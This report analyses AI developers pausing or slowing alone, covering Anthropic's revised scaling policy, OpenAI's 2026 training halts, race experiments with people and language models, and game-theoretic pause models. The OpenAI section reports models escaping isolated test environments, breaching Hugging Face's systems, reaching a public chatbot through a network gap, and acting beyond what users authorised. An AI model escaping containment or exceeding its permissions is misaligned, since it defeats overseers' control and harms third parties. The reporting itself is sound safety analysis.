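Anthropic still promises to maintain or improve its level 3 protections whatever other companies do. These include filters that block dangerous requests and answers, rewards for people who find ways around the filters, and security controls. The company also has to publish a list of safety goals and report on its progress, though it says these goals are not hard commitments.

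Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and in some cases have outsiders review it. If it finds that the industry is creating a high level of risk but goes ahead partly because rivals pose similar dangers, it must publicly explain how its models and safeguards compare with theirs. If the danger from rivals is a major factor in that decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

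The promises to delay are now in an appendix on competitors. The first two cover "highly capable" models, which version 3.0 defined as models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
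| It has strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall safety, and delay as needed until it can |
| It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily by delaying |

When Anthropic is ahead, it can use its lead as a reserve and pause for up to its catch-up time, which is how long a rival that keeps working would take to draw level. When all its competitors are careful, Anthropic acts as a conditional cooperator. The table has no promise to delay when the race is close and at least one competitor is careless, the case in which Anthropic would have been a sole cooperator.

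The condition that all competitors be careful is hard to meet. If four competitors each independently had an 80% chance of meeting the standard, all four would meet it only 41% of the time. Anthropic would also need strong evidence that they had met it, and it admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. If several developers adopted the same rule, each might wait for proof that the others were being careful, and they could all race even though all preferred to be careful.

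Later versions changed the terms slightly. Since April 2026 the policy has stated more clearly that Anthropic may also pause in other circumstances, and version 3.4 adds that the company would "strongly consider" doing so, which leaves the decision to its judgement at the time. In July Anthropic also clarified when automated AI research would make a model highly capable. If AI tools only offset a slowdown from other causes and overall progress stays constant, the model does not count as highly capable, even if progress would have been much slower without the tools. The first two promises apply only to highly capable models, so this definition partly determines when they take effect.

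### Did Anthropic break its promise?

The case against Anthropic is that it withdrew its promise to pause alone because competitors might not pause, which is when such a promise matters most. The company could not say that it had failed to foresee the problem, because it had called the policy unilateral, set out a narrow emergency exception, ruled out using other companies' dangerous models as an excuse, and promised to prepare financially for a pause. Anyone who joined, funded or trusted the company because of that promise has reason to feel misled.

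In Anthropic's defence, it had described its first policy as a framework that would evolve, and the policy included a procedure for changing it with the board's approval. The company had left the safeguards for the highest levels largely undefined, so it was never clear exactly what would have obliged it to pause. It could have kept the promise in name by defining those safeguards loosely enough to meet easily, but it said it had rejected that option because it would have undermined the policy's intent. It changed the text openly, before it reached the higher levels, and kept the safeguards it already had.

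The defence shows that Anthropic followed its own rules and probably never trained a model in breach of the promise. It does not resolve the main complaint, which is that people had reason to read the 2023 text as a commitment to accept a competitive disadvantage, and the company withdrew that commitment when a large disadvantage became likely. Competitors and governments now have less reason to rely on a promise that a developer can revise alone. That may hurt Anthropic too, since its new policy depends on developers being able to believe one another.

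### OpenAI's halts in 2026

OpenAI paused work after accidents with its own models. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that in July 2026 two models under test broke out of an isolated environment, reached the internet and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It let each type of work resume once that work was secure enough.

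On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a forthcoming model, had "critical" hacking abilities, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the critical level needs safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. OpenAI said it would slow work on Astra until those safeguards were in place.

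On 18 August 2026, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for doing well. During the pause, OpenAI strengthened its research systems, tested them against attack and extended its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while it ran smaller ones to check how the models behaved.

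OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its research but gave no total. It estimated that monitoring required extra computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models used. A company with a fixed supply of computing power would therefore use about a sixth of it on monitoring if it monitored everything it ran. Computing power was already scarce. By 11 September Astra was on sale, and demand for it had led OpenAI to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*.

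The second halt followed another escape. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reports that on 20 September an AI agent in training, which was supposed to search an offline copy of the web, found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, then decided to pause all other training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and tested the system further. It said it would not resume training the model involved, even though the training process had correctly penalised the behaviour.

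OpenAI had teams of its AI agents look for other ways out. The agents found unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how the company had set up its services, which had let them escape and reach the internet. The company fixed these and resumed training on 1 October, eleven days after the incident, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The full pause was probably slightly shorter, since OpenAI first stopped only the affected run.

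Other companies also benefited. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, and could have let attackers run their own code on other companies' systems. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that Brotli's developers released corrected versions after OpenAI told them about the flaw.

On 28 September, during the second halt, OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model did not stay well enough within the limits of what users had authorised. It persisted with difficult tasks better than earlier models did, and OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

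### Why OpenAI could stop alone

Siddiqui reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff in September that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with rivals, though agreement could be difficult. Less than two weeks later, OpenAI stopped its most advanced training without waiting for an agreement. This suggests that it thought a short pause was worthwhile even if nobody joined. Another breach could have led to lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation, and the pause reduced that risk whatever its competitors did.

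Gorbachev's first extensions of the Soviet nuclear test moratorium depended on hopes that the United States would stop testing too. OpenAI, by contrast, said it would resume once it had fixed and tested its own systems, and it did. Its pause therefore ended because it had served its purpose, not because OpenAI had given up on its rivals. The pause put no pressure on rivals to join, since their behaviour had no effect on how long it lasted.

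OpenAI's halts were short and covered only part of its work, so they are weak evidence of how long it would accept a real competitive loss. They also did not lead quickly to a shared pause. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted the August halt with a competitor that was speeding up.

OpenAI did make some restrictions permanent. It said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) that it now trained its most advanced models without live internet access and required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage of use. It acknowledged that such requirements slow its releases. The company had also argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any advanced training run of this kind. If such rules apply only to OpenAI, they are a continuing burden that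 its competitors can avoid.

### Moves towards a joint slowdown

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to slow down and let outsiders evaluate its models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, endorsed the idea. OpenAI has also said it will work with other leading developers on voluntary standards, with or without government support. It wants international standards to cover when development should slow or stop, even if that delays more capable models.

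The proposals met strong opposition. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, dismissed warnings of human extinction as "doomsday narratives", according to CBS News. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI and cryptocurrency czar, argued that AI companies should manage safety risks themselves. Other opponents said restrictions could let China overtake the United States. President Trump rejected calls for stronger guardrails and called the fear that AI could endanger humanity a "hoax". He and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, were due to meet executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta on 29 September.

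Amodei set out a more detailed plan in November, in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed a law that would require leading developers to assess their risks, accept outside testing and have independent evaluators work inside their companies. The government could block risky training. A developer that had built a much stronger model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei still opposed a general pause.

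A law of this kind would address two weaknesses of the voluntary promises. Outside testers could provide the evidence about competitors that Anthropic needs before its promises to delay take effect. Each developer would also lose less ground during a compulsory wait, because its domestic rivals would have to wait too after a similar advance. The law would not bind developers in other countries, so a company with a 60-day lead over a Chinese competitor could lose its whole lead in one wait. Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to their own advantage.

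## Experiments in which people and language models race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired strangers online in a simple version of a race between AI developers. Each participant ran an imaginary company. In every round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved their company forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. Both players chose at the same time, then saw each other's choice, earnings, progress and risk.

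A race lasted at least five rounds. After the fifth round and each later one it had a 20% chance of ending, so the average length was nine rounds. The player with more steps at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each. Players also earned something in every round:

| | The rival chooses Safe | The rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| The player chooses Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| The player chooses Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

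These payoffs come from dividing 4 units between the two players in proportion to their speed, then subtracting 1 unit from a Safe player's share for its precautions.

A player who chose Unsafe development risked a setback that wiped out everything it had earned in the race, including the prize. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, for example, a player who chose Unsafe in six rounds out of nine had a 40% risk. Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, so a loser kept its round payoffs however often it had chosen Unsafe.

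### What staying Safe alone costs

Take a race of nine rounds in which one player always chooses Safe and the other always chooses Unsafe. The Safe player earns 5.4 units from the rounds. It would have earned 18 by choosing Unsafe as well, so it gives up 12.6. It also finishes 4.5 steps behind, with 9 steps against 13.5, and loses the prize. The expected totals for an average race, after allowing for setbacks, are:

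| Maximum risk | Each player, both always Safe | Each player, both always Unsafe | Safe player against an Unsafe one | Unsafe player against a Safe one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 5.4 | 109.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 5.4 | 48.6 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 5.4 | 12.2 |

A player who alone stays Safe gives up 55.8 units at the lowest risk level, 21.8 at the middle level and 1.4 at the highest, where an Unsafe player usually loses everything.

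When the risk is low, most of the loss from choosing Safe comes in the first round. No choice is faster than Unsafe, so a player who chooses Safe even once can never catch a rival that always chooses Unsafe. If the player switches to Unsafe from the second round on, it earns 16.6 units on average and no prize. The first Safe round lowers its average payoff by 44.6 units at a maximum risk of 10% and by 10.6 at 60%, and each later one lowers it by 1.4. At 90%, the first Safe round raises its average payoff by 9.8 units, because a player who stays half a step behind keeps its round payoffs and never faces a setback.

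Waiting for the rival to start cooperating makes little sense in this game. If the rival switched to Safe after four rounds, both companies would then advance one step a round, and the sole cooperator would stay two steps behind. It could catch up only by choosing Unsafe while the rival chose Safe.

### What people did

Fernández Domingos and Han analysed 2,888 decisions that 338 participants made from the second round of each race onwards. Participants chose Unsafe 58% of the time.

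The researchers had registered two main hypotheses in advance, and the data supported neither. They expected more Safe choices when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but the share of Unsafe choices was 56% in both groups. They also expected participants' willingness to take risks, measured by a choice among gambles before the race, to predict how often those participants chose Unsafe, but it did not.

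An earlier model gave reason to expect a difference between the two groups, but the participants did not behave as it predicted. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race for a large prize that is close at hand. If Unsafe teams work 1.5 times as fast, they win prizes 1.5 times as often but can lose them to setbacks, so the group does better when everyone is Safe once the risk of a setback exceeds 33%. But an Unsafe team always beats a Safe one, and if teams copy the more successful ones, Safe behaviour spreads only when the risk exceeds 78%. At a risk of 60%, the group should therefore drift to Unsafe even though it would do better with Safe, while at 90% Safe behaviour should spread.

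After seeing this, Fernández Domingos and Han added the group with a maximum risk of 10%, which chose Unsafe 64% of the time. The difference from the other two groups is probably not due to chance, but the researchers recruited this group later and from a different mix of countries. About 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group. The difference is also no longer statistically significant in regressions that control for such characteristics.

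The main findings come from exploratory analysis that the researchers had not planned in advance. After an opponent chose Unsafe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe in the next round were about 2.4 times as high as after a Safe choice. A player with a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe after an opponent's Safe choice would therefore have about a 70% chance after an Unsafe one. The pattern resembles conditional cooperation in public goods games. But when the researchers accounted for differences between pairs in their general tendency towards Unsafe, the ratio fell to about 1.3 and narrowly missed statistical significance. Some of the association may therefore come from pairs in which both players favoured Unsafe from the start. Players who chose Unsafe in the first round were also somewhat more likely to choose it later.

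### Does falling behind make people less safe?

The effect of a player's position depended on what had just happened. These figures, worked out from the coefficients of the fullest regression, show how the odds of choosing Unsafe changed with each step of lead over the opponent:

| Player's last choice | Opponent's last choice | Change in the odds of Unsafe per step of lead |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | −26% |
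| Safe | Unsafe | −8% |
| Unsafe | Safe | +19% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | +23% |

After two Safe choices, players who were behind were more likely to choose Unsafe than players who were ahead, as the paper's title suggests. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the regression left out the player's first choice. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were ahead were more likely to choose it again than those who were behind. One likely reason is that choosing Unsafe is how players get ahead, so the leaders include many people who favour it.

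The rules also give players good reason to react to their position. Someone too far behind to catch up earns 1.4 more per round by choosing Unsafe and risks nothing, since losers never suffer setbacks. A leader has more to lose, and each Safe round lowers its chance of a setback. If it is two steps ahead of a rival that keeps choosing Unsafe, its catch-up time is four rounds, so it can choose Safe for three rounds and still be in front. Participants may have been responding more to these incentives than to any fear of falling behind. A real AI company in second place is not immune to setbacks, because its models can cause an accident too.

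Other race experiments found that people who fall behind do not always try harder. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, where players invested in research to reach a target first, tied players put in the most effort and followers the least. Zizzo (2002), in *Racing with uncertainty*, found that leaders invested no more than followers who were close behind. A follower in a patent race has to spend more on research to catch up, whereas in the AI race game the faster choice also earns more in every round, which makes it much easier for a follower to keep trying.

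### The four-strategy model

To interpret the results, Fernández Domingos and Han modelled a population whose members each follow one of four strategies and tend to adopt the strategies of those who earn more. One strategy always chooses Safe and another always chooses Unsafe. The other two copy the opponent's last move, as tit for tat does, but one starts with Safe and the other with Unsafe. Han and colleagues' earlier model had left out the one that starts with Unsafe, although many participants seemed to play that way.

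Once the copier that starts with Unsafe is added, always choosing Safe is not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels. Against a player who always chooses Safe, this copier takes a half-step lead in the first round, then chooses Safe for the rest of the race and wins. Over nine rounds, its risk of a setback is only 10% even when the maximum is 90%. It can expect about 99 units, compared with 59 if it had always chosen Safe, and its opponent gets 8.6.

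In the model, when the population responds strongly to payoffs, the most common strategy is always Unsafe at a maximum risk of 10%, the copier that starts with Unsafe at 60%, and the copier that starts with Safe at 90%. The predicted shares of Unsafe choices are then about 99%, 98% and 2%, compared with 64%, 56% and 56% in the experiment. The model came close to the data only when the researchers made copying almost insensitive to payoffs. At that setting, a player who meets someone earning 20 units more adopts the better strategy only about 55% of the time. The model helps to explain which strategies the rules reward, but it is weak evidence that those rewards shaped what people did.

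### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same two-player game to seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each model played against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, compared with 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 33% for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano chose it 54% of the time, close to the human average of 56%, and Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

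The models also responded differently to the maximum risk. Pham and colleagues give figures over whole races for five of them, shown here with the human figures from the second round onwards:

| Player | 10% maximum | 60% maximum | 90% maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
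| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |

Claude Opus 5 went further, choosing Unsafe almost always at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. This strategy suits a player facing its own copy, because two Unsafe players earn slightly more than two Safe ones when the risk is 10% and far less when it is 90%.

People varied much more than any single model. Pham and colleagues sorted the first five rounds of play into eleven common patterns, and people produced all of them. Almost all of GPT-5-nano's games fit three patterns, each consisting mostly of Safe choices. The opponent's last move best predicted the next choice for people and Claude Sonnet 5, while the gap between the players was the best predictor for GPT-5-nano. Even so, the method predicted human choices only slightly better than guessing.

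Two OpenAI models also played in groups of three, four and five. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time in groups of those sizes, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. These figures don't isolate the effect of extra rivals, because the round payoffs also change with group size. With five players, a sole Safe player loses 0.43 units a round while the others earn 0.86 each, so it would need a reserve to keep going. In groups, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe more often when it was last (33%) than when leading or tied for the lead (20%), but GPT-5.4-nano's choices barely depended on its position.

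A sentence in the prompt about the company's executive mattered far more. Pham and colleagues varied this sentence for five of their seven models. Changing the executive from very cautious to very willing to take risks raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. In people, measured willingness to take risks had almost no connection with how they played. The models were following a description, so their choices are little evidence of any risk preference of their own.

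A sensible-looking choice also does not show that a model has followed the race. Pham and colleagues tested how well Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly 17% of the time. They did not give this test to the seven models in their main comparison, which may understand the game better. Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, also found large gaps between models and people. In one of their two set-ups, people cooperated 28.5% of the time, while several open-source models cooperated more than 80% of the time.

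Games between identical copies of a model are especially poor tests of how long one player will cooperate alone. If the model always responds to the same situation in the same way, both copies choose Safe or both choose Unsafe, so neither has to decide how long to stay Safe alone. A better test would require pairing a model that mostly chooses Safe, such as GPT-5-nano, with one that keeps choosing Unsafe.

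### How closely the game fits the problem

In each round of the race, a player earns 2.4 for defecting alone, 2 for mutual defection, 1 for mutual cooperation and 0.6 for cooperating alone. Game theorists call this ordering Deadlock. It differs from a prisoner's dilemma because two Unsafe players earn more in each round than two Safe ones. Only the risk of a setback at the end can make mutual restraint worthwhile, and it does so when the maximum risk is above about 13%.

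If players had to choose one action for the whole race, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma only for maximum risks between about 13% and 51%. None of the three groups, at 10%, 60% and 90%, was in that range. At 60% and 90%, each player would do best to match the other, as in a stag hunt. Being able to switch during the race brings back the temptation to defect, since one early Unsafe round can win the prize at little risk. Even so, an Unsafe choice at 10% is not a failure to cooperate in the sense that matters for a sole cooperator, because both players would do slightly worse if both chose Safe than if both chose Unsafe.

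The experiment also leaves out harm to others. A setback destroys only the earnings of the player who took the risks, whereas University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model in which a catastrophe hurts every firm. Han and colleagues found that their theoretical results held when the racers shared the damage from a setback, but participants who knew their choices could hurt someone else might have behaved differently. Participants also could not negotiate or make binding promises. According to Teesside University's *An empirical study of safe development behaviours*, the project behind the experiment aims to test penalties for unsafe behaviour, rewards for safe behaviour and safety agreements. These could give a player who starts out Safe more reason to continue.

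## Models of an AI developer or country that slows down alone

Players in the race experiment could slow down but never stop, and a player who was behind gained nothing from the leader's progress. AI developers can stop their research, and those behind can copy much of the leader's work. Trailing developers catch up more slowly as less remains to copy, so a leader that stops can stay ahead for longer than one would expect from the size of its lead.

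### How long a leader can stand still

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates the catch-up time for a leading country and one follower. In the simplest version, the follower's own research moves it forward by a fixed amount a each month. Copying also closes a share δ of the remaining gap each month. (This δ is not the discount factor, which has the same symbol.)

When the leader halts, a gap of G shrinks by a + δG a month. The quantity G + a/δ therefore shrinks at the constant rate δ. It equals G₀ + a/δ when the leader halts and a/δ when the follower draws level, so the catch-up time is

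ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δG₀/a.

The ratio u compares the follower's progress from copying with its progress from its own research at the moment the leader halts.

Suppose the leader is six months ahead, the follower has been keeping pace, and the catch-up time is twelve months. These figures require a u of about 3.9, which means that copying supplies 80% of the follower's progress at first. If the gap starts at 100 points, it closes like this:

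| Months since the halt | Gap left | Monthly progress from copying | Monthly progress from own research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 13.3 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 59 | 7.8 | 3.4 |
| 6 | 31 | 4.1 | 3.4 |
| 9 | 12 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 3.4 |

A follower that copied nothing would keep moving at 16.7 points a month and catch up after six months. A follower that initially got half of its progress from copying would need about eight months.

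The twelve months and the six-month lead are both assumptions that come from the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts and policy proposals on AI. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) reports that the group puts the leading country's lead at four to eight months and thinks its closest rival would need about a year to catch up. Gan did not measure the amount of copying directly, but used the formula to infer it from these estimates. A four-month lead would imply that copying supplies 94% of the follower's progress, and an eight-month lead would imply 58%.

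### Why the time runs down

Gan's main calculations use another version of the model, in which research accelerates as computing power grows and AI systems do more of it. Computing power doubles every six months. Gan again sets the lead at six months and the initial catch-up time at twelve. In this version, copying closes 10.6% of the gap each month and supplies 81% of the follower's progress at first.

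Here the catch-up time falls even while both countries are pausing. Suppose both agree to pause, and the follower later resumes in secret. The leader is then cooperating alone without knowing it. The gap is the same as on the first day, but the follower has more computing power to close it with. It would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated at once, 8.6 months if it cheated after a year and 5.7 months if it cheated after two. An inspection system that takes ten months to detect cheating would be fast enough at the start but too slow a year later. Without copying, the catch-up time would fall proportionally faster, from 6.0 months to 3.3 and then 1.7, because extra computing power speeds up research but not copying.

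Gan estimates how long an agreement to pause could last by modelling it as a prisoner's dilemma. Each country gets 3.2 for advancing while the other waits, 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race and 0.6 for waiting while the other advances. If the other side detects cheating in time, it resumes too and the cheater gets only 1.0, so a 32% chance of detection is enough to make cheating unprofitable. But as the catch-up time falls, reaching that 32% takes more monitoring, which both countries have to pay for. At the monitoring cost Gan chose, the agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. Halving that cost extends the agreement to 31.8 months of the planned 36, and doubling it rules out any agreement.

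These payoffs assume milder dangers than the rest of the model. With the model's own risks, a race at the start of the pause would be so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to cheating by resuming. The leader would then gain from cooperating alone, and the follower could exploit this because the threat to resume would not be believable. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less deadly, and the threat becomes believable after about six months. By then the catch-up time is already falling, and the agreement can hold only until month 10.4.

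### Slowing down without losing the lead

A leader can also slow down instead of stopping. Once the follower catches up, it has nothing left to copy, so the leader keeps its lead if it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research would. In the accelerating version, the follower's own research runs at 13.1% of the leader's full speed. Research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so the leader can match this with 1.7% of its usual research computing. It normally uses half of its computing power for research, so the minimum is about 0.86% of the total. In one of Gan's cases, a leader that uses only 0.5% of its total computing power for research loses its lead after about 20 months.

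A leader that cuts its capability research to the minimum can make catastrophe more likely than if it had cut less. If the leader spends 25% of its computing power on safety research, the modelled risk of catastrophe is 67% when it spends 0.85% on capability research and 41% when it spends 5%. The slower leader causes less danger itself, but it gives a less careful follower time to nearly catch up at a high level of capability.

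Gan also models a leader that halts alone for twelve months and moves its research computing to safety work. The risk of catastrophe falls from 80% in a full-speed race to 29%. If the follower halts too, the risk falls only slightly further, to 27%. The follower's cooperation matters mainly because it allows a longer pause. A leader pausing alone loses its lead after a year, whereas a joint pause of two years lowers the risk to 7%.

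These results assume that the danger ends for everybody when one country builds AI that surpasses human experts in every field, perhaps because that country can then protect the rest. If the follower instead keeps going until it builds such a system too, the leader's lone pause reduces the risk only from 99% to 94%, and even a two-year joint pause leaves the risk at 79%.

Falling behind temporarily may also matter less than the twelve-month limit suggests. Gan calculates that if the leader waited three years while the follower advanced, the follower would overtake it, but the leader would still finish first, in month 39.6. This is because the follower would move slowly with nothing to copy, and the leader would restart with far more computing power. The limit is strict only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because a country could use it against its rival before either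 finished.

### One of three labs

Labs within one country compete for customers and are exposed to one another's accidents. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three equal labs that each devote a fixed share of their computing power to capability research. A lab that finishes earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab wipes out all three. When the labs race, they devote 50% to research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% risk of catastrophe. The common rule that maximizes their joint profits would cut the research share to 0.06%, lengthen the period to 69 months and lower the risk to 6%.

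Gan then holds one lab at a low share and lets the other two respond. The last column below follows from Gan's formula for a lab's payoff, which combines the chance of survival, the time until the lab finishes, the value of its business, and its chance of winning the prize.

| Lone lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk of catastrophe | Risk if a rule bound all three | Change in the lone lab's payoff |
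|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 75% | none |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | −2% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | −4% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | −21% |

When one lab almost stops, it achieves 27% of the risk reduction that a rule binding all three labs would. Most of this reduction comes from the lab's own restraint. If its rivals had stayed at 50%, the risk would still have fallen to 61%, so their slowdown accounts for only about 4 percentage points of the 18-point reduction.

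When one lab slows down alone, its chance of winning the prize drops from 33% to about 1%. If its business without the prize is worth 1, its payoff falls from 0.48 to 0.38, while each rival's rises to about 1.0. Slowing down alone is therefore not worthwhile for the lab, although it makes everybody considerably safer. Under the common rule, each lab would get about 1.6.

A lab that cuts its research from 50% to 5% loses only about 4% of its payoff, because its better chance of survival makes up for most of the drop in its chance of winning the prize. The risk still falls by ten percentage points. A lab that wanted to set an example could get more than half the effect of an almost complete halt while giving up about a fifth as much of its payoff.

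### Why rivals may slow down or speed up

When one of three labs almost stops, each rival's chance of winning the prize rises from a third to about a half. Each rival then has a reason to speed up, because a month's head start improves its chances slightly more than before, but also a reason to slow down, because it has more to lose in a catastrophe.

Which reason is stronger depends on the size of the prize. Gan assumes the prize is worth three times the rest of a lab's business. A month's head start then adds 2.5% to a rival's payoff when all three labs race and about 2.25% when one has dropped out, so the rivals slow down. If the prize were worth half as much as the rest of the business, one lab dropping out would raise the gain from 0.71% to 0.75%, and the rivals would speed up. For small cuts by one of three labs, the two reasons balance at exactly the prize Gan assumes, and the rivals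 do not respond.

A pledge by all three labs to stay at 0.06% would not hold either. A lab that broke it and finished a month earlier would raise its payoff by 2.75%, of which 2.5% comes from better odds of winning the prize and 0.25% from getting its reward sooner. The extra danger would lower its payoff by only about 0.08%. A binding rule removes most of this temptation because all the labs finish together, so none improves its odds. Gan finds that labs would also slow to the agreed pace if each immediately published everything it discovered, because none could then get ahead.

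### A leader that waits for its rival

In the three-lab model, each lab fixes its research share once and cannot react to what the others do later. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any moment. Each firm can advance at any speed from 0 to 1, while safety research advances at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. A disaster would end both firms' profits, and it can happen only while the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's, where α is larger than β.

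Fudenberg and Koh study a strategy they call pacing. A leader that has moved ahead of safety pauses until either safety or its rival catches up. If safety catches up first, the leader advances at safety's speed while the rival closes the gap. Once both safety and the rival have caught up, the two firms advance at safety's speed.

Whether this works depends on the effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster that would give racing from a safe starting point the same value it has in the model. If two firms race together instead of keeping pace with safety, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). This is the model's first cutoff, and racing together is better for both firms if the effective hazard is below it. The second cutoff is (1 − g)α, the growth a firm gives up by slowing down when its rival will race regardless. It is higher than the first because the rival's progress hurts the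 firm whether or not it slows down.

In Fudenberg and Koh's example, α is 2, β is 1, g is one half and the discount rate is 3, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The leader starts level with safety and 0.1 ahead of its rival. It can race at once, or keep to safety's speed until the rival draws level. They set the effective hazard at 0.9 and give payoffs of 0.3448 for racing and 0.3396 for slowing down against a rival that never stops racing. The other values follow from their formulas:

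| Effective hazard | Leader races at once | Leader slows, rival keeps racing | Leader slows, then both keep to safety's speed | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.435 | 0.389 | 0.370 | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
| 0.9 | 0.3448 | 0.3396 | 0.370 | Racing or pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.313 | 0.322 | 0.370 | Pacing, but not constant racing |

In the middle case, the leader's decision depends on what it expects the rival to do after catching up. If the leader slows down, it loses 1.5% if the rival races on and gains 7% if the rival slows too, so it should slow down if it thinks the rival is at least 17% likely to do the same. A sole cooperator makes the same comparison with its conversion chance, but here the leader learns what the rival will do as soon as the rival catches up.

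Above the upper cutoff, the leader gains from slowing down even if it is sure the rival will never stop. It avoids all risk for a while, which is worth more than the lead it gives up. But it gains only from a brief slowdown, because once the rival pulls ahead, the rival's capability determines the danger and the slower firm can no longer reduce it.

The leader must also be close enough to safety for waiting to make sense. If safety research is far behind, pausing means living with existing dangers and losing growth for a long time, so the leader prefers to keep racing.

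Secrecy makes pacing harder. Fudenberg and Koh consider the case where each firm sees its rival's models only on release, which comes after a delay. A firm can then race unseen and build a lead before its rival responds. Between the two cutoffs, firms can keep pacing only if the delay is short enough, while above the upper cutoff they can do so whatever the delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay.

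### A safer player that feels bound to race

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) argues that a developer that takes more care than its rivals has the strongest reason to race rather than slow down alone. In its model, two players compete to deploy an extremely capable AI. The first to deploy takes the whole prize, and a catastrophe hurts both equally, whoever causes it.

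Suppose the prize is worth 10, deployment costs 2, a catastrophe costs each player 100, and each player's system has an 80% chance of being safe. Deploying first is worth −14 on average, but letting the rival deploy is worth −20. Each player therefore rushes to deploy, although it expects a loss. Raising the cost of a catastrophe to 1,000 makes both options worse by the same amount, so deploying first is still better by 6.

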